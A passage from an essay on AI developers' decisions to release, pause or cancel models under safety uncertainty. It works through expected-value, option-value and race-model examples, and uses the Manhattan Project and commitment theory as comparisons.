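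The last question is whether the investigation can finish before the company takes a step it can't undo. The company can often make time by postponing that step, as OpenAI could have done with the GPT-4o update that some of its testers had doubts about.

| News | Answers | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's test leaked, two weeks before release | Yes to all four | Reopen the plan and retest the filter |
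| Customers complain again about waiting | Not new | Keep the plan |
| A rival announces a similar model | New, but a premise only if the plan depended on being first | Usually keep the plan |
| During a pause, a report says that rivals have dropped their safeguards | Yes to all four | Check the report and stay paused meanwhile |

A company that has committed to holding back usually has more time to investigate, because it can keep holding back while it does so. The delay has drawbacks, but the company can still end the pause later. A company that has committed to a release may reach the release date before it finishes investigating. If the unresolved premise concerns safety, it should normally postpone the release, because it can still launch later but may be unable to reverse the harm from launching too soon.

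The four questions don't prevent a company from looking only for the answer it wants. The harmless requests in the launch team's test were new evidence about a premise, they could have changed the decision, and the team had two days to look. The team was right to look again, but it needed to check all 1,000 requests.

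## How to compare continuing, pausing and cancelling

A developer that has reopened a plan can compare continuing, pausing and cancelling by expected value if it can put rough numbers on the outcomes. An option's expected value is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. The following example is invented, and its amounts are in millions of dollars.

A company has spent 500 on a model and is about to release it behind a safeguard. If the safeguard works, the release gains 100. If it fails, the release loses 300, counting the harm to everyone. The company could instead pause, which costs 20 and reveals whether the safeguard works, or cancel, which neither gains nor loses anything further.

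At first the company puts the chance of failure at 5 per cent. Releasing is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 300, or 80. If the company pauses, it will release the model if the safeguard works and cancel it if not, so pausing is worth 0.95 × 100 − 20, or 75, slightly less than releasing.

Then a late test produces a warning. The test gives a warning with probability 0.6 if the safeguard fails and 0.1 if it works. In 1,000 releases like this one, 50 safeguards would fail and 30 of those would trigger the warning, while the 950 working safeguards would trigger 95 false warnings. Only 30 of the 125 warnings would be genuine, so the warning raises the chance of failure from 5 to 24 per cent.

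| Option | Value if the chance of failure is p | Before the warning (5%) | After the warning (24%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 − 400p | 80 | 4 |
| Pause | 80 − 100p | 75 | 56 |
| Cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the warning, the safeguard is still likely to work, and releasing is still better than cancelling. But pausing is worth 52 more than releasing. The 500 is not in the table because it is a sunk cost.

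### When to pause and when to cancel

If the safeguard works, the company gets its 100 whether it releases now or after a pause. The pause costs 20 for certain and avoids a loss of 300 with probability p. Pausing is better when 300p is more than 20, or when p is above about 6.7 per cent. In general, a company should pause when the chance of failure exceeds the cost of delay divided by the loss.

Cancelling is better than pausing when even a conclusive check is unlikely to lead to a release. Pausing is worth 100(1 − p) − 20, which is negative when p is above 80 per cent.

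The gain of 100 affects only the second threshold, so a model's high expected profit is a reason not to cancel it. Profit is a reason not to pause only if the delay would lose some of it, for example to a rival, and that loss counts as part of the cost of delay.

Weather forecasters use the same rule. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) consider people who can pay to protect themselves against bad weather, such as a governor who can evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. If protection costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, the governor should act whenever the chance of the hurricane is above 10 per cent. They also found that a single yes-or-no forecast of heavy rain was worthless to users whose protection cost very little or very much compared with their loss. A testing team that reports only "pass" or "fail" creates a similar problem, because at 24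 per cent it might well report a pass even though the company should pause.

The example assumes that a company can respond to a fault only by cancelling. If it could repair the safeguard for another 30 and then release, a failed check would still leave it with 70. Pausing after the warning would then be worth 72.8 instead of 56, and cancelling would never be the best choice.

### Checks that can be wrong

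The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when the decision-maker learns something first. After the warning, a company would expect 76 if it could learn for free whether the release would fail, and 4 if it had to choose immediately, so it should pay up to 72 to find out. Before the warning, this information was worth only 15, so a pause costing 20 was not worthwhile. The value peaks at 75 when the chance of failure is 25 per cent, which is when releasing and cancelling are equally good.

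Real checks can give wrong results, so these figures are upper limits. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) recommends estimating the value of what the particular experiment can teach, and not funding the experiment if it costs more than that, unless there is a separate reason to run it.

Suppose the company's check catches 90 per cent of bad safeguards but also rejects 10 per cent of good ones. After the warning, pausing is worth 0.76 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.24 × 0.1 × 300 − 20, or 41.2. That is less than the 56 it would be worth with a perfect check, but still far more than the 4 from continuing. Pausing is now the best choice when the probability that the safeguard is bad is between about 11 and 58 per cent, compared with 6.7 to 80 per cent for a perfect check. If the check caught only half the bad safeguards and rejected 30 per cent of the good ones, pausing would be worth −2.8, and the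 company would do better to decide without pausing.

A clean test result may be much weaker evidence than it looks if even a bad safeguard rarely fails. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a run of harmless answers should change an estimate of risk. Suppose a bad safeguard lets harm through once in 100 requests and a good one once in 200. If 520 test requests all come back clean, the company's estimated probability that its safeguard is bad falls from 24 per cent to about 2 per cent, and the company can release. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers the probability only to about 20 per cent.

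A company can run more tests, but choosing a better test can greatly reduce the number needed. By Kaur's calculation, one failed attack by a team that would break 90 per cent of bad safeguards and 10 per cent of good ones is as informative as about 4,400 clean requests in the one-in-1,000 case. Those success rates are illustrative, and a company would have to measure its own team's rates by having the team attack safeguards already known to be good or bad.

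### Harm that falls on outsiders

The loss of 300 includes harm to people outside the company. If the company expects to bear only 50 of it, through lawsuits and lost customers, its threshold for pausing rises from 6.7 per cent to 40 per cent (20/50). After the warning it values releasing at 64 and pausing at 56, so it releases. It gains 8 compared with pausing and imposes an expected loss of 60 on everyone else.

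The company can agree with its critics that the chance of failure is 24 per cent and still disagree with them about the pause. Better testing therefore won't settle the disagreement, but making the company pay for the other 250 would.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find the same problem in a model of many industries adopting a risky technology. Society does best to adopt it gradually while learning about the risks, but firms that do not bear all the damage do not do this. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator that does not know what a firm has learned or how much harm to others the firm ignores. They show that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how fast the firm can expand and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. For example, the regulator might let the firm serve a small number of customers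 this month and more next month if nothing goes wrong. Their proof assumes that the regulator sets the cap in society's interest.

Outsiders can also lose from a delay. If customers would lose 10 by waiting for a useful model, the total loss from the pause is 30 and the threshold is 10 per cent.

### A chance nobody can estimate well

An AI developer cannot check its risk estimates the way weather forecasters can, by comparing a season of forecasts with the weather that followed. It has launched too few models like the one it is about to release to see whether safeguards it gives a 24 per cent chance of failing fail about that often.

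The company often doesn't need an exact figure for the chance of failure. If everyone there agrees that it is between 10 and 60 per cent, they can stop arguing about the figure, because pausing is best throughout that range. Their disagreement matters when the range includes a threshold at which the best option changes, as it would if estimates ran from 2 to 30 per cent.

The company could then compare each option's worst regret, meaning the most it could fall short of the best choice. At 2 per cent, releasing is worth 92 and pausing 78, so pausing has a regret of 14. At 30 per cent, releasing is worth −20 and pausing 50, so releasing has a regret of 70. Pausing therefore has the smaller worst regret. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses this method to choose rules for dividing computing power when nobody knows how well safety research will work. The result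 depends heavily on the ends of the range, so whoever sets the range largely decides the result.

### Option value and irreversibility

A company that releases an AI system now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Economists first studied this kind of loss in environmental decisions. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that leaving a wild area undeveloped has extra value if people may later learn what the area is worth, because development cannot be reversed.

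The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Waiting and then keeping the forest is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it proves ordinary. Waiting and then clearing it is worth 140 in either case. An owner who waits to find out can keep a valuable forest and clear an ordinary one. If the two cases are equally likely, that averages 230, whereas promising now to keep the forest forever averages 190.

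Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related idea for business investment in 1994, treating the chance to invest later as an asset that a firm uses up by investing now. The value of that asset is therefore part of the cost of investing. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found in simulations that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

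Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that the two ideas measure different things. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is what learning adds if the decision-maker has already postponed. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the overall gain from being able to postpone and learn. After the warning, the pause is worth 56, but it would be worth 4 − 20, or −16, if the company learned nothing, so the quasi-option value is 72. The Dixit–Pindyck value is 56 − 4, or 52, because it also subtracts the cost of the delay. Before the warning, the figures are 15 and zero, so a company would be wrong to cite the 15 as proof that it should wait.

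Waiting has this value only if it reveals something that can still change the decision. If the managers would release the model whatever the check showed, their pause would be worth −16. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) similarly cautions that a firm's staged decision about adopting AI is a real option only if the firm still has a meaningful choice at the end.

A pause meant to give safety research more time also has to produce results. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of such research provides. Models already in use can still cause harm during the pause.

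### Training runs, limited access and published weights

Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. A developer needs a narrower test, such as how much of the harm it could still prevent after discovering a fault.

| Decision | What the developer can undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
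| Stop a training run | It can restart from a saved copy of the model | The lost time |
| Give a few customers access | It can withdraw the access | Harm already done, and whatever users learned |
| Publish the model's weights | It can take down its own copy | Every copy that other people have made |

Pausing a run, as OpenAI did with its largest run in August 2026, is the easiest of the three options to reverse. The delay can still do lasting damage if a company runs out of money or loses staff during it, and that damage belongs in the 20.

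Limited access may be better than either a pause or a full release. Suppose the company lets a few vetted customers use the model during the delay. Their fees halve the loss from waiting to 10, and their use reveals whether the safeguard works, but a failure among them would do 30 of harm. This option is worth 90 − 130p, or 58.8 after the warning, slightly more than the pause. Before the warning it would have been worth 83.5, more than the 80 from a full release. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* argues on similar grounds for small experiments instead of a pause in AI development.

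Limited access loses that advantage if a failure among the vetted customers would cause harm of 50. Its value after the warning is then 54, and the full pause is once again the better option. The advantage also depends on the company noticing the failure in time, which OpenAI failed to do with the Hugging Face break-in.

If a model is good at hacking, limited access can also let defenders use it to repair their systems before attackers get it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) finds that the effect of such a release depends on how far the defenders' model is ahead of the attackers', not on how capable the models are. But its estimates come from a panel of language models, so it is weak evidence about any actual release.

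If the safeguard is a separate filter, even an excellent one provides little protection once the weights are published, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. A successful check of the filter therefore doesn't show that publishing is safe. The company should compare publishing the weights with continuing to run the model on its own computers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that the security value of restricting access depends on which people it delays, for how long and from doing what. It also recommends that a release memorandum define what would reopen the decision. A company that publishes weights has to do most of that thinking beforehand, because reopening the decision cannot bring the copies back.

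### Losses too large for the sum

One objection is that a large enough potential loss makes even careful estimates of profit and delay irrelevant. If a failure would cost $3 trillion, the threshold for pausing falls to $20 million divided by $3 trillion, or one chance in 150,000. Hardly any test could show that the chance of failure was lower than that, so the company would pause for ever.

The rule compares releasing with a pause that will settle the question. If another month of testing could not change the decision, the company should stop testing and choose between releasing and cancelling. With a loss that large, it should cancel unless the chance of failure is below about one in 30,000. This threshold is severe, but it is appropriate if the loss is real and nobody can produce better evidence.

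A developer can also leave catastrophe out of the cost-benefit calculation by setting a limit on its risk and comparing only the options that stay under that limit. Gan studies a limit similar to the AI Futures Project's proposal of 1 per cent a month for each company. In his scenario, one way of dividing computing power reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent, from 75 per cent at full speed, but gives up 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. He reports the risk and the lost value separately, without assigning a monetary value to the catastrophe. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, so the percentages illustrate the method but are weak evidence of the actual danger.

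A ceiling on risk is the better method for catastrophic harm, because a company cannot use a higher sales forecast to justify exceeding it. But someone still has to decide how high to set it, and monthly figures can be misleading, since a risk of 1 per cent a month adds up to about 11 per cent over a year.

### Estimates that suit the person making them

A manager who wants to release can also choose numbers that favour releasing. After the warning, lowering the chance of failure from 24 to 6 per cent would be enough, as would cutting the loss from 300 to 80 or raising the cost of delay from 20 to 75.

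But each change is more than threefold, and a reviewer can ask what evidence supports it. Without the calculation, the manager might say only that the risk seems acceptable and the delay expensive, which is much harder to check. The numbers give less protection when the options are close, because a small, unnoticed change can then reverse the answer. In those cases the company also loses less by choosing wrongly, provided the other estimates are honest.

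As a further safeguard, *EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes that when a company is deciding whether to rely on an AI system, the business owner, the model's owner and a separate risk team agree on the thresholds before anyone sees the results. They then use the cautious end of each estimate's range, so if the chance of failure in the release example were estimated at 12 to 40 per cent, they would use 40. A good score on one measure cannot make up for a bad score on another. The proposal would make it harder to adjust the threshold after a bad result, but the three parties could still agree on a convenient loss figure at the start, especially if none of them represents the people who would be harmed.

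## Continuing for a new reason after the first one fails

A manager who can't justify a plan with numbers may offer a different reason for it. Suppose a company is building a model to help hospitals find security flaws, and the hospitals choose another supplier. The manager now wants to finish the model for banks. This is a substitution of reasons, in which a new rationale replaces the one that failed and the plan continues.

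Continuing for a new reason is often fine. Banks need security too, and the company may not have thought about them while the hospitals looked certain to buy. But the new reason is a rationalisation if people accept it because it lets the plan continue, and would have accepted almost any other reason that did the same. Outsiders may struggle to tell the difference, since the manager says "banks will buy it" in either case.

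### Would the organisation start the plan today?

A simple test is whether the organisation would take over the project today, as it now stands, for the new reason alone. Past spending is a sunk cost, so it should not affect the answer. If finishing the model would cost another $20 million and the banks would pay $30 million for it, a newcomer who inherited it half-finished would complete it, unless they had a better use for the money.

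"Alone" means without the reason that failed, so other reasons that still hold can count. If the banks would pay only $12 million and an insurer would pay another $12 million, the two sales together would cover the remaining cost, though neither would by itself.

The test is also about this particular plan, and a new reason usually calls for a somewhat different plan. Banks, for example, might want to run the model on their own computers. If the company changes nothing, a reviewer should ask whether anyone has thought carefully about banks. The new reason is more credible if someone wrote it down before the hospitals pulled out, and less credible if it is the third reason in a row.

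If the company loses a customer, it can find another. But if the filter fails, the banks' money does not protect the people hackers might use the model to attack. To justify continuing after a safety premise fails, the company needs reason to think that the danger is smaller than it looked or that stopping would not reduce it.

### The Manhattan Project without a German rival

The Manhattan Project lost its original reason for building the first atomic bombs before it finished them. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls that he was writing his thesis when a colleague told him about the project. He refused to join and went back to his thesis, but after about three minutes he began to pace the floor and think about Hitler.

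The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first, but it rested on little evidence. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about the German work, and the warning also helped him argue for speeding up his own programme.

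By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but would not consider the question settled while there was room for doubt. The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, went into Europe with the Allied armies to find out how far the Germans had got. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) quotes the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, who wrote that in November 1944 the team found "irrefutable documentary evidence" at Strasbourg that Germany had no atomic weapons. The first American test was eight months away. Goudsmit wrote that account years later, and at the time he wanted confirmation, which came in the spring of 1945.

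Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory, sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He was the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons, according to the introduction to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, he explains that once the Germans had abandoned their project, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He had already begun to doubt that Germany could build a bomb first, because even the Americans were taking so long. In March 1944 he had also heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally.

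Rotblat wrote this 40 years later, and some details are uncertain. In the 1989 interview, he remembered Groves describing the Soviet Union as one purpose of the project, not the real one. He also said that James Chadwick, who led the British team, had told him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb. That was before Strasbourg, but it fits what British intelligence already believed. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of Rotblat's departure "far more complicated" than the 1985 article, though "no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of his papers conflict with his account. But in both 1985 and 1989 he gave the same reason for having joined, and his argument for leaving depends mainly on that reason.

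Rotblat also reports why others stayed, though he disagreed with them. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations were right, and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

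Curiosity fails the test, because hardly anyone would start a weapons programme to check a calculation. Fear for one's career is not a reason for the project to continue, though it may explain why a scientist kept quiet. The war with Japan is a much better reason, because it was already under way when the project was racing Germany, and a government that inherited the half-finished work in late 1944 might well have finished it to end that war.

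But fighting Japan called for a different plan. A bomb meant to deter a German bomb might never be dropped, but Japan had no bomb to deter, so the United States would be using the weapon first. Szilard (1945) raised this problem in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, which seventy scientists at the Chicago laboratory signed in July 1945. He wrote that Germany's defeat had "averted" the danger of an atomic attack on America. The signers accepted that the war had to end quickly and that atomic attacks might be effective, but they asked the president not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender.

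In *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard said that an earlier version of his petition rested on "purely moral considerations". The final text also made the practical argument that if the United States used its lead without restraint, it would find it harder to bring atomic weapons under control after the war. The petition did not reach the president or the secretary of war before the bombing of Hiroshima.

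Groves had a reasonable case for continuing until the intelligence was confirmed, since a mistake about a German bomb could have been catastrophic. After that, the case for finishing rested on the war with Japan, and the strongest objection was more about how to use the bomb than whether to build it. The project made that question hard to raise. Security officers forbade Rotblat to discuss why he was leaving. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, Robert Wilson, who stayed and headed the research division, recalled that the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was unwilling to discuss the moral implications with him.

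If Rotblat remembered the dinner correctly, Groves had a second purpose well before Strasbourg. He may therefore not have needed a new reason to continue when the scientists who had joined only to stop Hitler lost theirs.

### The argument from rivals

An AI developer whose safeguard has failed may argue that stopping would do no good because its rivals would carry on. Anthropic used a version of this argument in 2026 when it withdrew its pledge to pause. The full argument has four premises: others will continue, they are less careful, the developer's stopping would not slow them, and being at the frontier lets the developer reduce the risk. The first and third imply that much of the harm will happen anyway. The second and fourth imply that the developer's presence makes things better, and a developer could accept one of these pairs while rejecting the other.

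There is good evidence that others will continue. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work, days after Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. One developer cannot make the rest stop. But the decision about a particular release depends on a narrower claim, that a rival will soon release something equally dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all paused or delayed some work in 2026. For governments, even the general claim that others will continue is disputed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

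The claim that rivals are less careful may also be true. Some developers publish less about their safeguards than others, and a company that tests thoroughly has some reason to think it does better than average. But each company knows far more about its own precautions than about its rivals', so several can each believe they are the most careful. Anthropic's decision to keep working in August is weak evidence of carelessness, since Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that worried OpenAI. If a developer turns to this argument because its own filter has failed, it has also just learned that it was less careful than it thought.

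On the third premise, a rival with its own money and customers may treat a pause as a chance to catch up. But its choices may also depend on what it expects the first developer to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game between developers that are either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe developers get 59 points each, but a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets 5.4. If an unsafe developer avoids disaster, it gets 121.6 against a safe rival or 68 against an unsafe one. If it doesn't, it gets nothing.

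If unsafe development leads to disaster 30 per cent of the time, it averages 85 points against a safe rival and 48 against an unsafe one, and it is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 70 per cent, each developer does best by copying the other. Safe development then averages 59 points against a safe rival, compared with 36 for unsafe development, but only 5.4 against an unsafe rival, compared with 20. Copying becomes the best choice at about 52 per cent, and above 92 per cent safe development is always better. Between those thresholds, a developer that switches to safe development gives its rival a reason to do the same, so the third premise is false there. The points are invented, so the thresholds do not apply to real companies.

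The fourth premise has a sound basis, because researchers learn most about the faults of advanced models by working on them, and governments are likely to listen to the companies that build them. But this is a better reason to train a model than to release one, since a developer can pause a release and keep studying the model. A place at the frontier also depends on keeping the people who make that position useful. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its pause. A careful company that pulls ahead may also make its rivals more dangerous if falling behind makes developers less safe, as the title of the 2026 race experiment suggests.

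### How much rests on the 80 per cent

In the earlier release example, a pause costs 20 and a failed safeguard does 300 of harm, so the company should pause if the chance of failure is above 6.7 per cent. Now suppose that 80 per cent of the harm would happen even if the company paused, because a rival would release a model with the same fault. The company can't change that 240, so it should be left out of the comparison, like a sunk cost. The release then adds only 60 of harm, and the company should pause only if the chance of failure is above 20/60, or 33 per cent.

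After the warning, the chance of failure is 24 per cent. Releasing is now worth 0.76 × 100 − 0.24 × 60, or 61.6, while pausing is still worth 56. The company therefore releases a model it would otherwise have held back.

| Share of the harm that would happen anyway | Loss attributable to the release | Pause if the chance of failure is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 6.7% |
| 50% | 150 | 13% |
| 70% | 90 | 22% |
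| 80% | 60 | 33% |
| 90% | 30 | 67% |

At a 24 per cent chance of failure, the decision changes from pausing to releasing when the share rises above about 72 per cent. Two managers who estimate it at 70 and 80 per cent will therefore decide differently, and nobody knows enough about rivals' unreleased models to settle which estimate is right. The share should also be lower if two faulty models would do more harm than one, or if the rival's release would come months later and give people time to prepare.

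The company also has to treat benefits the same way as harms. If a rival will soon sell a similar product, customers lose little by waiting, and much of the profit the company gives up goes to the rival. If others would make up 80 per cent of the cost of delay, the cost to society falls from 20 to 4, and the threshold is 4/60, which is again 6.7 per cent. The 33 per cent threshold therefore depends on discounting the harm to outsiders while counting the company's own losses in full.

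The share also depends on the rival's plans, which can change. Suppose two developers' models have the same safeguard, which works for both or fails for both. If it fails, one release does 240 of harm and two do 300. Pausing costs each developer 20, and prevents an expected loss of only 14.4 if the rival releases but 57.6 if the rival pauses too. Each should pause if the other will, and together they would spend 40 to prevent an expected loss of 72. If both release because each expects the other to, the 80 per cent is accurate only because both acted on it.

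### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which every team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where the "enmity" e measures how much the team minds losing. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

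Suppose first that all the teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is the better choice if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e to stay in front. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the lead is at least as large as e, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

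If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each weighs a better chance of winning against the added risk of disaster if it would have won anyway. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε/n to the team's expected loss from disaster. The gain and loss balance when s is µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. The table gives the chance of disaster calculated from the model's formulas, including a case where each team knows only its own capability.

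| Race | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does a larger µ, which means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous on average. A developer that announces how capable its unreleased model is could therefore push a close rival to take more risks. But news that the rival is far behind, such as the Alsos mission's discovery, should have the opposite effect, because a developer with a large lead can take precautions without falling behind. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

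Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a reckless, low-skilled team is then less likely to win. With µ and e both at 1, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 75 per cent if no team knows any team's capability, and from 83 to 80 per cent if every team knows them all. So a team that drops out lowers the risk a little, even though the others carry on.

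A defender of the argument from rivals can answer that the model gives every team the same motives, so it doesn't cover the case where an unusually careful team drops out and leaves the race to reckless ones. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster is equally bad for every firm. A company that expected outsiders to bear most of the harm would take more risk than the model predicts. The teams in the model also choose their safety levels only once, whereas a real developer can pause, see how its rivals respond and then decide again.

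## Commitments meant to withstand later judgement

A developer that reconsiders its plan after every move by a rival keeps its options open, but nobody can rely on it to hold back, and it may talk itself out of a precaution it needs. Precommitment, which means restricting its later choices or attaching penalties to some of them, can help with both problems. A precommitment is useful only if it holds when the developer would rather drop it, which makes it hard to say what the developer should do when one of the precommitment's premises fails.

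### Binding oneself and influencing others

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster took his main example of self-binding from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He knows the song will tempt him, and he trusts his present judgement more than the judgement he will have while he hears it.

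The ropes hold Ulysses whatever his reason for wanting to be free. If he saw a rock that the helmsman had missed, the crew could not hear his warning and would assume he was struggling because of the song.

Elster later doubted that the comparison suits constitutions, because the people who write a constitution often bind other people. Similarly, company executives who adopt a rule may bind successors who disagree with it for good reasons, so they cannot assume that every later objection comes from temptation.

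The economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in how a commitment changes what other people do. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he describes a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so he would refuse it. A seller who knows about the bet and has no better offer will accept $16,000. The buyer gains because the seller can see that he will not give way, not because the bet corrects any fault in his judgement.

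A pledge can both restrain the company that makes it and influence others. Suppose a company promises not to release any model until outside testers have examined it for a month. The promise protects the company from its own impatience, and it may also persuade a rival to test for as long or a government to put off a stricter rule. If the company later drops the promise, the rival or the government may already have acted on it.

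### Plans that look wrong when the time comes

Ulysses needs the ropes because his judgement will fail, but Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a good plan can be hard to keep even when everyone's judgement is sound. In one of their examples, it would be best for society if nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people build there anyway, the government's best response is to protect them with dams, so people who foresee this will build.

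Suppose, with invented numbers, that the houses are worth 30 to their owners, the dams cost 50, and a flood would do 80 of damage without the dams. Once the houses are there, the government should spend 50 to prevent 80 of damage. The country ends up 20 worse off than if nobody had built. If the government could convince people that it would never build dams, they would stay away and the country would lose nothing.

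A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan in advance but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. In a simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's model, people first make a decision x, which depends on the policy π they expect, and society's payoff is S(x, π). By the time the policymaker acts, x is fixed, so the best policy satisfies ∂S/∂π = 0. In advance, the best policy satisfies ∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dπ) = 0, because the expected policy also affects x. The two conditions give the same answer only if people ignore future policy or their decisions don't affect the payoff.

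Kydland and Prescott's best-known application is to inflation. In their model, inflation reduces unemployment only when it is higher than people expected. Suppose unemployment is usually 5 per cent and falls by half a point for each percentage point of inflation above what people expected. Suppose also that society's loss is 8 for each point of unemployment plus half the square of the inflation rate.

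| Inflation people expect | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 40 |
| 0% | 4% | 3% | 32 |
| 4% | 4% | 5% | 48 |

If people expect no inflation, the policymaker's best choice is to create 4 per cent inflation, which reduces the loss from 40 to 32. But people can work this out, so they come to expect 4 per cent, and the country gets inflation with no fall in unemployment. It would do better under a rule that kept prices stable.

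The month of outside testing can fail in the same way. If the product team expects a waiver, it will spend that month building the model instead of finishing early to leave time for the tests. By the launch date, the company has to choose between skipping the tests and disappointing its customers. Skipping them may then look like the less bad option, so the team's expectation of a waiver makes the company more likely to grant one.

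The toxin puzzle has a similar structure, and someone capable of resolute choice would keep to the plan unaided. Kydland and Prescott instead rely on outside constraints, such as a law against building on the flood plain. Their argument does not depend on ignorance or surprise, so it gives no reason to keep a rule after a discovery that nobody allowed for. They mention that a plan can deal with uncertainty by making each decision depend on observable events, but a company can't list every such event in advance.

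### The cost of rules, discretion and escape clauses

A company can apply a rule without exceptions, or it can use discretion and decide each case as it comes. Suppose the company with the testing rule faces two sorts of launch. In 90 per cent of launches, nothing unusual has happened, but a manager with discretion would skip the tests to launch sooner, and the faults that the testers would have caught would cost $10 million. In the other 10 per cent, circumstances have changed, and keeping to the rule costs $50 million. For example, the model that customers already use may turn out to have a dangerous flaw that the new one would fix.

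The rule has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50, or 5, and discretion has an expected loss of 0.9 × 10, or 9. The rule is therefore better, although it gives a bad result in one launch out of ten. Discretion would be better if circumstances changed in more than one launch in six.

An escape clause is a stated condition under which a commitment may be set aside. In 1989 the economists Robert Flood and Peter Isard proposed combining a rule for normal times with discretion in exceptional ones. Susanne Lohmann developed the idea in a 1992 model, in which a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but can dismiss the banker at some loss to itself. The banker follows a strict policy most of the time and relaxes it after an extreme shock, knowing that the government would otherwise dismiss them.

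Suppose using the escape clause costs the company 15, perhaps because it has to publish its reasons and pay for extra monitoring after the launch.

| Arrangement | Normal launch (90%) | Changed circumstances (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule without exceptions | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Discretion | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Rule with an escape clause | 0 | 15 | 1.5 |

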